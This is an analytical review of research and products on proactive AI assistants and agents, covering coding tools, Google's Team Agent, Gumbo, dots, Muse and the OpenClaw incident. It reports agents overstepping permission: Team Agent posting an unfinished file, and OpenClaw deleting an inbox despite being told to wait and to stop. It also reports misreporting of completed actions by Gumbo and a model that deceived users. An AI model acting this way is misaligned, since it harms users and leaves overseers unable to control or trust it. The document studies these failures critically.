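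Three studies of proactive assistants tried different triggers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, added unrequested suggestions to a chat assistant. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built Codellaborator, which could also edit the code. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested ProAIDE, which suggested improvements to code quality. One of its triggers was a commit, when a developer records a finished set of changes in the project's history.

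| What the programmer does | Chat assistant | Codellaborator | ProAIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Suggests after 5 seconds, at most every 20 seconds | Considers helping after 30 seconds | No reaction |
| Runs the code | Suggests at once if there is an error | Responds to the run and offers help with errors | No reaction |
| Edits or selects code | Waits | Considers helping after a finished block, a long paste, a comment or a 15-second selection | No reaction |
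| Uses AI editing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Offers help after an unclear request or a rejected edit |
| Commits changes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Offers a review |

When an event occurred in Codellaborator, the editor sent the code and the cursor position to a language model, which chose from a short list of actions that usually included doing nothing. If the user ignored an offer made during a pause, the software waited 30 seconds longer before the next one.

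As with Lumière, the same event can mean different things. Participants said they were usually thinking hard during long pauses, which Pu and colleagues had assumed meant low mental workload. Codellaborator treated a comment in the code as a possible request, but one participant wrote comments as "helpful little notes for myself".

### More tests passed, with or without a welcome assistant

Chen and colleagues recruited 65 students, who spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version offered up to three one-line suggestions, which students could expand and copy. Another version added a button for previewing the changes in the code. The "persistent" version cut the minimum wait from 20 seconds to 5 and offered up to five suggestions.

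| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version improved students' results about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying", a reaction that productivity measures alone would not have shown.

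*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* summarises the result as 90 per cent preference against 47 per cent. Each student compared one proactive version with ordinary chat, so these figures do not come from a direct choice between the two versions. The persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the model's suggestions, so its timing may not have been the only problem.

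A more serious alternative explanation is that some of the productivity gain may have come from better information rather than from offering help unasked, since the proactive assistants could read the student's code and the ordinary one could not. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" for that reason. A fairer comparison would use a chat assistant that could read the code but responded only to questions. The proactive versions also had a button for requesting suggestions, so students had asked for some of the help they received.

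The questionnaire measured how useful students found the assistants, but not how much control they felt they had. When suggesting improvements, however, several students wanted to choose when the assistant was active or how often it made suggestions, which the experiment had not allowed. One feared that constant suggestions would leave programmers without a proper understanding of their own code.

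### Codellaborator and the visible cursor

Pu and colleagues gave 18 computer science students three small Python projects, each with a different version of Codellaborator. The first version responded only to prompts. The second could also send messages and edit the file unasked. The third did the same, but showed its presence with a moving cursor, a status bubble with messages such as "Writing code..." and a temporary highlight on new code. It also attached conversations to the lines they concerned.

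Anything the proactive versions added to the file stayed there unless the student removed it. If a student asked for an undo, the model was instructed to explain that it could not remember the file's earlier contents.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Prompts only | Proactive | Proactive, with presence and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

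Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the one that waited for prompts. Disruption fell from 4.61 to 3.78 when the assistant's presence and context were shown, but neither this drop (*p* = 0.131) nor the rise in awareness was statistically significant. Showing presence and context may reduce disruption, but the experiment doesn't establish the abstract's claim that they "alleviated disruptions". It also couldn't have shown whether the cursor or the attached conversations were responsible for any improvement. Eight students said the visible presence helped them follow what the AI was doing, while others found it distracting or thought it took up too much of the screen.

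Students spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response with either proactive version, compared with 34.5 seconds with prompts only. But they took about 17 minutes per project on average, with no significant difference between versions, so the claim that proactive help made them more efficient also needs qualifying.

The software intervened unasked 398 times. Students engaged with 212 of these interventions, ignored or missed 138, and found 48 disruptive. They were most likely to engage after pasting several lines (73 per cent), writing a comment (69 per cent) or running the program (67 per cent). Pu and colleagues concluded that the boundary between two subtasks is a good time to intervene. But students ignored about half of the messages that followed a finished block of code, many of which contained only an acknowledgement and an offer of more help.

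### Control and ownership of the code

Six students worried about relying too much on the AI and losing control. One felt they were "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. In another case, the assistant asked who should write an import statement, the student offered to do it, and the assistant wrote it anyway. Four students said they still had overall control. Questionnaire ratings of control did not differ significantly between the three versions, but with only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

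Two of the four who felt in control had a different objection. One said that the more proactive the assistant was, the less ownership they felt. The other was "extremely uncomfortable with such automation" because "that is not my code", but would still have loved to have one at home. This closely resembles the reported reaction to Eager and suggests that people may dislike a takeover because the result no longer feels like theirs, a problem that a better "stop" or "undo" command would not solve.

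A third student did not mind, felt no emotional attachment to code, and pointed out that many people in a company change the same files anyway.

Both experiments used models that are now old, GPT-4 for Codellaborator and GPT-4o for the chat assistant. Current models would probably make fewer irrelevant suggestions. But they can also write much more of a program, which could make the loss of ownership worse.

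### Five days with ProAIDE

Kuo and colleagues studied proactive help outside the laboratory. In May and June 2025, professional developers used ProAIDE on their own projects in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. When an event triggered ProAIDE, it showed a small notice. Developers could open the suggestions, dismiss the notice or ignore it, and the code changed only if they applied a suggestion. An earlier version had opened the chat panel by itself, which developers in a pilot study found intrusive.

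The study recorded 229 interventions:

| Trigger | Number | Opened | Dismissed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Rejected AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% | About 8% |
| Commit | 155 | 52% | No separate figure | No separate figure |

One developer said that after a commit they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Another said the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". These comments support the idea that people welcome help more at the end of a task than in the middle. However, the offers differed in content as well as timing. After a commit, ProAIDE offered to review finished work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help with something the developer had just refused. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to offer the same review at both moments.

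Opening a suggestion isn't evidence that a developer felt in control either. They may open one out of curiosity and resent the interruption, or dismiss one and still feel in charge. The final questionnaire covered usability, reliability, intrusiveness and efficiency, but not felt control. In comments on control, one developer wanted to call up the help with a keyboard shortcut, while another wanted the software to move to the chat "without even asking me".

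Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to accept or copy a suggestion once it appeared. The average was 45.4 seconds in 33 chats that ProAIDE started and 101.4 seconds in 50 that developers started. The researchers take the difference as a sign that proactive suggestions were easier to understand. But in the chats it started, ProAIDE mostly supplied patches that were ready to apply. Example snippets, which take more work to adapt, made up 15 per cent of suggestions in those chats and 42 per cent in the ones developers started. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for matched pairs, although they had balanced the two groups by drawing sessions at random.

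Faster acceptance may not be desirable, since a developer who accepts a patch in half the time may have checked it less rather than understood it sooner. Only 27 per cent of the developers who completed the questionnaire considered the chat suggestions reliable, and 47 per cent felt comfortable accepting them.

### The developers who stopped

The usage data came from 18 machines at the start, but only 8 were still active by the fifth day. Kuo and colleagues conclude from the stable engagement rates that repeated use did not make the offers after commits less useful. However, engagement rates can stay stable even as interest falls, if the least interested people leave first.

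Suppose ten developers open 35 per cent of their notices and eight open 65 per cent. If everyone receives the same number, the overall rate is about 48 per cent. The first ten then stop using the software, and the other eight become less interested and open only 48 per cent. The overall rate is unchanged, although every developer is opening fewer notices.

Developers had up to ten days to complete five days of use, so some who stopped using ProAIDE may have been busy or working in another editor rather than unhappy with it. Fifteen people completed the final questionnaire and gave the feature a good usability score of 72.8 out of 100. But the usage data were anonymous, so the researchers could not link them to the answers and compare the views of people who stayed with those of people who left. The best sign of acceptance is that eight participants kept using ProAIDE after the required five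 days.

### SpotMe's separate settings for perceiving and acting

ProAIDE's users could refuse each offer of help, but several wanted to set rules for future offers. SpotMe, the dashboard assistant built by Khan and colleagues, lets people set such rules by separately limiting what it can observe, how it participates and what kinds of help it gives.

The project began with 14 people exploring a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. A hidden researcher played the assistant and intervened 70 times without being asked. Participants took up 38 of these interventions, which Khan and colleagues used to define eight kinds of help, including finding a view, correcting a misreading, interpreting a pattern and suggesting where to look next.

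Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sends a language model the previous 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model describes the situation and looks for a useful contribution. It then assesses the strength of the evidence, the benefit of helping, and the possible harm from staying silent or intervening. This resembles Horvitz's expected-utility rule, but with verbal judgements instead of numbers.

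For example, a SpotMe user might say that 70 per cent of the incidents involved Black people when the chart shows 35 per cent. The evidence of a mistake is strong, so SpotMe corrects it directly. When the evidence of what the user needs is weaker, SpotMe asks first.

SpotMe doesn't rely on the model alone to enforce the user's limits. It removes any disabled source of information before the model receives the rest, and a separate check enforces the limit on participation after the model has answered. Someone who chooses "Silence" therefore has actual control over unrequested help, even if the model would otherwise have offered it.

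### What sixteen people chose

Sixteen people with a wide range of jobs, including police officer and journalist, tested the finished system. They first used it with every information source turned on and direct help allowed. Then they read its reasons for acting or staying silent, tried out the settings, and chose the ones they would want on their own computers. Seven chose "Assist", which permits direct help, four chose "Ask" and two chose "Silence". The other three said their choice would depend on the situation.

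Nine people left every source of information on, and four of them chose "Ask" or "Silence". A single setting would not have allowed that combination. One wanted to explore the data alone before getting help. Another wanted SpotMe to follow everything silently so that it would already know the context when asked a question.

SpotMe's log included its reasons for staying silent. Three participants had thought that SpotMe was slow or waiting for a question, and realised from the log that it had decided not to step in. On average, participants gave 6.44 out of 7 to the statement that these entries helped them understand its decisions. They didn't always agree with the decisions, though. One wanted to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time", but the log had no control for this. Five could see what SpotMe had recorded but not how it had inferred, for example, that they were confused.

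Knowing what SpotMe detected could also create work for users. One participant highlighted text on purpose because SpotMe tracked clicks. Another expected to have to click and scroll more deliberately with the microphone off, and found the idea "a little bit" tiring. Such users have more control over what the software detects, but they also have to behave in ways it can interpret.

People reported understanding the settings. On average, they rated their understanding of how the limit on participation would affect SpotMe at 6.19 out of 7, and their understanding of the limits on perception at 6.13. Although control was the study's subject, Khan and colleagues report no rating of felt control, not even for the questionnaire statement "I felt in control of how SpotMe participated during my dashboard exploration".

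Even a high rating would have been hard to attribute to the settings, because nobody used a version without them. Everyone started with the most permissive settings, so some who kept them may have just accepted the default. Participants had read SpotMe's explanations and become familiar with the dashboard before they chose their settings. Two said they would want less direct help with familiar material, so practice alone could explain some of the more restrictive choices.

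Researchers could test the settings by giving one group separate limits and another a single control for how proactive SpotMe should be. Both groups would need to use it on their own computers for several weeks, with starting settings assigned at random, and then rate how in control they felt.

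## Google's Team Agent in workplace chats

Each SpotMe user could choose how much the assistant observed and how much it helped. Individual settings are harder to offer in a group chat, where everyone reads what an assistant posts. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a group-chat assistant called Team Agent. They describe the setting only as a large technology company, but all of them, including the agent's main developers, work at Google.

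Team Agent had its own account, so a team could add it to chats, documents and code repositories as it would a new colleague. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory. People could call on the agent by tagging it, but it also acted on what it read. If someone mentioned a software fault in a chat, the agent could file a bug report without being asked. It could also schedule a meeting, turn a discussion into a document, or send someone a private message. Its developers gave it a friendly manner to encourage people to treat it as a teammate. They also let it react with emojis because these are brief.

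Companies now sell similar agents. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that joins channels in the workplace chat program Slack and can follow up on neglected threads without being asked. Hale's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced a Gemini agent for businesses, which gets its own Gmail account.

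### The controls

| Control | What it did | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed opt-in | Each member agreed before the agent joined the team | Members knowing what they were agreeing to |
| Default access | An administrator chose the folders, documents and bug lists it could use | The administrator's judgement, though members could adjust access to files |
| Allow list | The agent could start private conversations only with people on the list | The administrator setting up and explaining the list properly |
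| "#NoAgent" tag | The agent could not read a message, document or bug with this tag | Someone adding the tag in time |
| Removal | The team could take the agent out of a chat or withdraw its access to documents | Colleagues accepting the loss of its help |

These controls limited what Team Agent could read and whom it could contact. They didn't require it to ask before filing a bug or creating a document, although a team could give it standing instructions.

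### Seventeen interviews

More than 20 teams, including researchers, product staff and technical support, used Team Agent over five months. Their chats with the agent contained over 41,000 conversational turns, more than 11,000 of them written by the agent. In June and July 2026, HCI researchers at Google interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, including 11 software engineers. Some had used the agent for five months, others for a week.

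The interviewers had not helped design the agent. Its developers saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotes, then reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical details. This separation probably made it easier for participants to criticize the agent, though they were still talking to colleagues about software their employer had built.

The researchers chose people with positive and negative attitudes, so the interviews show a range of reactions but not how common each was. They also relied on what participants remembered and did not check it against the agent's logs. All the participants worked for one company, where employees were already keen to experiment with new AI. People in a hospital or a town hall might be less patient with an agent's mistakes, or have less time to correct them.

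### Access to a file and permission to share it

One participant kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant replied that it looked good and that they looked forward to showing it to everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. Team Agent had permission to open the file, but the participant had not agreed to let anyone see it yet. The "#NoAgent" tag would have prevented this only if the participant had foreseen the problem. A human colleague with the same access would probably have understood from the reply that the poster wasn't ready.

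The agent also made other mistakes because it missed what people at work usually leave unsaid. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, as if being in the team's workspace meant the executive would help fix them. It turned casual brainstorming into "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read". On another team, it mistook differences between successive versions of documents for contradictions and left many comments. The next morning, the notifications took many developers away from their usual work.

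Only the person using Eager had to deal with its wrong predictions, but Team Agent's mistakes took up the time of people who had not asked for anything. A developer who ignored the comments could not be sure that colleagues would do the same.

The developers tried to protect confidences by keeping private conversations with the agent out of its group chats. A fixed rule like this can prevent leaks, but it will also block some sharing that people want. One participant sometimes wanted to tell the agent something privately for it to use in its work for the team, as they would with a human programme manager. Another pointed out that even engineers could not always tell which information to share widely.

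### Messages about tone

Team Agent's developers wanted it to encourage healthy communication, so they gave it a coaching role. In one chat it failed to recognise a sarcastic joke and sent a private message objecting to the language and mood. A participant from that team was "freaked" out. Another participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained. Some people moved to private chats without it, one to discuss hiring and another to keep a sense of autonomy.

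These participants felt less free in what they wrote, whereas people in most of the earlier cases worried about what the software would do to their work or settings. Part of the participants' discomfort was about being watched, and one compared the agent to Big Brother. The company's existing chat and e-mail programs collected and stored data in much the same way, as Qadri and colleagues point out, but they did not comment on people's jokes as the agent did.

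One participant suspected that their team used its chat less after the agent arrived, but the study did not measure this. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues that makes the suspicion more plausible. Students in 33 small groups had about 18 minutes to decide whether to rescue a stranded climber. In 16 groups, an AI replaced one of the three members. The two students in those groups responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging. However, the AI was the most talkative member of every group it joined, so a quieter one might have had less effect. Established teams might also react differently.

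Team Agent could also disrupt a chat without criticising anyone. When it reacted to a request for help, colleagues sometimes assumed that a person was dealing with the problem, so they said nothing. During a lively debate, it suggested that two people meet to discuss their differences, although they were happy to continue in the chat. One participant noticed that such an offer creates a social obligation, because each person now has to turn down a meeting with the other. Doing so in front of a colleague takes more tact than dismissing an unwanted code completion, which a programmer can do by continuing to type.

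### An opt-in that a participant did not remember

The allow list was supposed to limit the agent's private messages to people who had agreed to receive them, but one participant objected to the messages and did not remember "anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it". Qadri and colleagues use the complaint to show that the control depends on how an administrator sets it up and explains it, but they do not establish what went wrong on this team.

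The administrator may have put everyone on the list without asking, in which case the participant had no control over whether the messages started. Or the participant may have agreed and forgotten, or never learned how to get off the list, and so had some control but did not feel it. Clearer information would fix the second problem but not the first. Letting each member view and edit their own entry would help with both, especially if every private message linked to it.

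Every member signed individually before Team Agent joined a team, but one participant still felt it had been "thrust upon us". Anyone who refused might have deprived the whole team of the agent or had to explain themselves to a manager. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023) reports a similar problem from focus groups about sensors that monitor employees. Power relations at work can make it so hard to say no that consent becomes "meaningless".

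Consent is simpler when each person has a separate assistant. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* describes a week-long trial in which 16 people set up their own AI partners, choosing what role each would play and when it would step in. One writer could have a critic that interrupted often without disturbing the other 15. But if one member of a team makes a shared agent more talkative, the whole team has to read its messages.

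A team also cannot count on discussion to produce a setting that suits everyone. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, 89 people took part in small group chats and then judged independently when, if at all, an AI should have contributed particular messages. When they reconsidered after seeing the others' choices, they kept their original ideal moment 85 per cent of the time. Some may have agreed with their group from the start, so the figure does not measure how much disagreement remained.

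One person's choice about Claude Tag can affect a whole channel. According to Anthropic's help page, the agent may reply without a mention by default. A team can use a short command to quiet it in a thread or remove it from a channel, but a member can add it back. Only an administrator can switch it off so that an invitation doesn't bring it back. Someone who never wants to hear from it therefore depends on an administrator, and if the administrator agrees, colleagues who like the agent lose it too.

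### What people valued in Team Agent

The participant who said the agent's comments had interrupted developers also called it a "lifesaver". People relied on it for administrative chores, tracking changing projects, and passing information between teams.

In one case, a technical lead asked the agent to suggest a good design document. It found one that a participant had posted a month earlier and that had got lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. The participant benefited without having asked for anything. But the agent was responding to the lead's request, so the case is better evidence that it can search well than that it should act unasked.

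In other examples, the agent did act on its own initiative. It found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. It nudged two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread. It also privately messaged a participant because their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant was pleased.

Several people wanted the agent to push back more. One said it should challenge colleagues as a good programme manager does, and did not want it to be "really deferential". A manager could imagine it pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody else dared to. In another team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking. It replied privately that it would prefer to receive such criticism offline, and the lead was impressed enough to show the message to the group. Others thought feedback should come only from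 human managers.

This disagreement also appears outside Google. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 802 Microsoft employees about the qualities they wanted in AI. Each person rated some of a list of 75 qualities. Proactivity was one of 17 that more than a tenth of respondents considered unimportant or harmful. One objected that AI "took action prematurely that I didn't intend to take at all", which left them to repair the damage. The survey asked about AI tools in general, but its much larger sample makes it less likely that Team Agent's critics were just a few unusual people.

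How the agent was introduced also influenced what people thought of it. One team adopted it as part of its own long-running effort to change how it wrote complex reports. A member of that team compared it to a puppy that was fun and full of potential but not yet trustworthy. A participant on another team forgave its errors, saying "it's all learning curve, so I'm okay with it". But the participant who felt the agent had been imposed called it the one "who speaks the most who is least invited".

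Qadri and colleagues conclude that people who had a say in the agent's introduction felt some ownership of it and tolerated its failures. Paynter similarly thought that Familiar's users felt in control because they had chosen to start it. Both explanations are plausible, but enthusiasts may be more likely to adopt a new agent and to forgive its failures. To separate the effect of choice from that of enthusiasm, a company would have to compare similar teams that were and were not given a choice.

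### Earned autonomy

The participant who had felt the agent was imposed said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." They might have accepted more independence from the agent if it had come gradually. Another participant compared Team Agent to a junior employee, who would get easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well.

Earned autonomy means an agent starts with narrow permissions and gets wider ones as it proves reliable. Two teams improvised a version of this. One treated Team Agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. The other kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". Maes also expected trust to grow with use, but her agents began with almost no knowledge and could do little at first. Team Agent could act on its own from the first day, so teams that wanted a gradual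 start had to arrange it themselves.

It is hard to tell what a good record proves about the agent. One participant noticed that it did some things very well and others very badly, which is rare in people. It might be excellent at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". After fifty useful bug reports, a team would still know little about whether the agent should message a vice-president.

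*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by granting autonomy separately for each skill. An agent starts by only observing. A person must authorise the first increase in autonomy, and later increases also require evidence that the agent performs that skill well. If the quality drops, the system automatically reduces the agent's autonomy. Under this scheme, Team Agent could file bugs on its own but still need approval to send private messages.

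*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts that an agent may gain freedom gradually below a fixed limit, but argues that good performance should not raise the limit itself. For example, a team might decide that the agent may never share a member's file without asking. Even an excellent record would not by itself change that rule.

A user may not want an agent to act every time, even after it has earned permission. *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people about an imagined employee, Riley, who says she might forget to update a draft. They were generally comfortable with an AI offering her a reminder, but more hesitant about it contacting her teammates to arrange a shared work session, because this involved other people and might commit her to help she did not want that day. They wanted the person receiving help to decide each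 time, even if she had saved a preference.

Team members would also have to agree on what counts as good performance. A participant who admired the agent's private reply to the engineering lead might want to give it more freedom to comment on people's behaviour, while someone who had received a complaint about a joke might want to take that freedom away.

### An instruction with no visible result

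A participant said they had told the agent to stop responding so much, and it replied "Sure". "I have no idea where that updated in her memory," they said, using the female pronoun their team had given it. They couldn't tell whether the agent had stored the instruction, whether the instruction applied to every chat, or how long it would last.

A shared agent adds another uncertainty, because one person may ask it to comment less and a colleague may ask it to comment more an hour later. The same participant compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. If the team could see a list of current instructions and who had given them, members would at least know that they disagreed. Anthropic keeps a log of everything Claude Tag does and who requested each task, but according to the announcement, the log is for administrators, who may not be the people trying to find out why their request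 had no effect.

People are likely to keep giving such instructions in conversation, especially if they have no other way to control the agent. In one part of *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held a discussion with an AI and had no explicit controls to silence it. They managed it with remarks such as "Hold up, Lisa", which influenced when it spoke. How polite and helpful they found the AI affected how much they tried to restrain it. Team Agent's friendly manner may therefore influence whether people use the control they have.

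### Gradual release, markers and rollback

Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams tightly limit an agent's initiative at first and extend it as trust grows. They also want chat programs to mark actions started by an AI, and collaborative software to give agents separate permissions and let people reverse an agent's work cleanly. They based these proposals on the interviews and did not test them.

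A clear marker might have stopped colleagues from mistaking the agent's reaction for a person's offer of help. Rollback could have removed the agent's mistaken comments in one step. Qadri and colleagues found that the existing software made it hard to isolate and undo a series of the agent's edits, presumably because the software's designers had expected people to make the changes.

But rollback couldn't have restored the developers' lost time or made anyone forget the unfinished poster. To prevent mistakes like these, the agent has to get permission before it acts. Gradual release would have protected the poster only if the team had treated sharing a colleague's file as a separate permission and not yet granted it.

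## Personal agents that act across a user's accounts

A personal agent serves one person, unlike Team Agent, which colleagues had to share. It may also have access to its user's mail, calendar, passwords and bank card, whereas Eager could change only HyperCard stacks.

### A model of the user built from screenshots

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the recent research system closest to Eager. The system follows everything on a person's screen and infers a list of statements about her, called a "general user model". Eager had to detect a repeated sequence of actions, but a language model can draw a conclusion from a single screen.

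When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot. One model describes what is on the screen and what she did, and a filter tries to remove anything she wouldn't want recorded, such as a bank password. Another model then writes statements about her and gives each one a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, it might write "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and guess, with a confidence of 0.4, that she needs a suit. As new evidence arrives, the software looks up related statements and rewrites them.

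Shaikh and colleagues first tested the method on e-mail. Eighteen people each supplied their last 200 messages and judged ten of the resulting statements. They marked 76 per cent as correct, including all those with the highest confidence.

The confidence scores were less impressive. The researchers measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17. If 76 per cent of statements are correct, giving each a confidence of 0.76 would score about 0.18, so the individual scores added little. In a later test with screenshots, 79 per cent of statements were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much because an underconfident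 program is more likely to withhold useful help than to act on a false belief.

In one case, the software recorded the contents of a phishing message in a participant's inbox as the participant's own interests. This mistake would matter more in an agent that could spend money. Someone might be able to influence such an agent just by sending its user an e-mail.

### Gumbo and its five users

The researchers used the model to build Gumbo, an assistant that prepares help without being asked. It decides which suggestions to show with a version of the expected-utility rule from LookOut, whose designer, Eric Horvitz, also worked on this project. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion is useful, *B* its benefit, *F* the cost of an unwanted interruption and *M* the cost of withholding useful help. Gumbo shows the suggestion if

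*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*).

With invented values of 5 for *B*, 4 for *F* and 1 for *M*, the software would show any suggestion with a probability above 0.4. A language model estimates all four quantities from what the software has inferred about the user. She doesn't have to choose numbers, but the formula has no separate penalty for taking a decision away from her. It also treats each suggestion separately, and so many passed that the researchers had to limit them to one a minute.

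Gumbo then does as much of the task as it can without irreversible effects. It might find shops that rent suits, but it wouldn't order one. Eager waited for a click before it ran anything, whereas Gumbo has often done the work by the time its user sees the suggestion. The results stay in a separate window, where she can ignore them, and she can edit or delete any statement about herself.

Five people had Gumbo on their computers for five days, and on the first day it only observed. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two wanted to keep using it. Gumbo had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, and this participant was pleased that it offered ideas for a honeymoon but "didn't try to redo the whole thing". Observing users can therefore help a program leave them the tasks they want to do themselves, which a confidence threshold alone can't do.

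Participants were uncomfortable mainly with how much information Gumbo had about them. One found it "kind of scary" that the software understood how they worked. Another was intimidated at first but stopped worrying after a day. Participants also wanted to control which of their activities the software could draw conclusions from, and one would have preferred it to ask before assuming they didn't know PowerPoint.

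Participants in the trial did not rate how much control they felt, and the researchers had turned off Gumbo's ability to operate the computer, so nobody experienced a takeover like Eager's. The participants were also unusually trusting, because they knew the researchers or knew someone who did. "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing," one said.

### Dots and Muse

Companies now offer agents that operate computers and accounts. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots, initially for some of its more expensive plans (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was limited because the agents need a lot of computing power and the company wanted to learn how people used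 them (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

Both products run in the cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. The table draws on the companies' descriptions, including Meta (2026) and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Details of the December update come from *dots* (2026), by the Japanese news site oaoage.

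| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Conversations and the apps the user connects | Conversations, connected apps and posts saved on Instagram |
| What it does unasked | Looks for savings, spots clashes in a schedule, texts the user | Suggests menus and shopping lists, pursues goals the user has shared |
| What needs approval | Each purchase, and signing in to websites with saved passwords | Sensitive actions such as sending an e-mail or buying something |
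| How the user reviews it | A screen that lists what it is watching and doing | A record of everything it has done and plans to do |
| How she stops it | Deletes a task from that screen | Disconnects a service or limits its access |
| How she reverses its actions | Card protections for some disputed purchases | Returns on eligible purchases, and a request to "forget" something it has learned |

OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, says that the user approves a purchase by checking the shop, items, total and card, then confirming with her face or fingerprint. For other actions, she defines what the dot may do on its own. Muse's users can also adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

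The ability to reverse an agent's actions is the weakest of these controls. A refund can undo a purchase, but Meta describes no general "undo" command. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test in which a journalist's dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule. If an agent declines the wrong invitation, the host may book someone else before the user notices.

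A record of past actions also has to be accurate. Gumbo told one participant it had scheduled reminders so he could watch a basketball game during working hours, but it could not send any. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. The article on their launch reports that OpenAI had just abandoned the newer GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. It would be safer for the surrounding software to log completed actions than to rely on the agent's own account.

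### Habits, goals and schedules

Much of what these agents do follows users' explicit instructions rather than their observed behaviour. For example, a user can tell ChatGPT to prepare a summary whenever new information appears in a particular work channel, choosing both the trigger and the action herself.

A user who asks a dot to look for flats within her budget sets the goal and leaves the steps to the dot. She has less say over the details, but she knows why it is searching.

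In an example from OpenAI, the dot detects that a television a user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. She never asked it to watch the price. Similarly, Muse may turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a shopping list, even if she saved it only because it was funny. In both cases the software infers what she wants from something she did for another reason.

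A smaller OpenAI feature is closer to Eager's green highlights. Since October 2026, its coding program Codex has been able to predict the user's next message and show it in the message box. Pressing Tab accepts the text but doesn't send it.

Complaints about these three kinds of help may therefore have different causes. A user who dislikes a summary she scheduled can change her instruction. If the agent files a refund claim she didn't request, she may object to the inference behind it, and she can't prevent the next claim by changing an instruction because she never gave one.

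### An agent that its user could not stop by phone

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw. She had told it to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a short post on X, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

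According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main one it deleted more than 200 messages. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says she lost her entire inbox.

The instruction to wait had been part of the conversation with the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the loss of this instruction to context compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of a long session to make room for more. The larger inbox filled that record, and the shortened version left out the instruction. The agent's weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence for giving it more freedom, because the test inbox was too small to cause the failure.

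Her messages telling the agent to stop also failed. Willison describes screenshots in which she sends urgent messages while the agent continues to run commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option". She told it afterwards that it had stopped only when she ended all its processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent wrote that it had broken her rule and would not do so again, but that promise would give her little protection if a later compaction removed it too.

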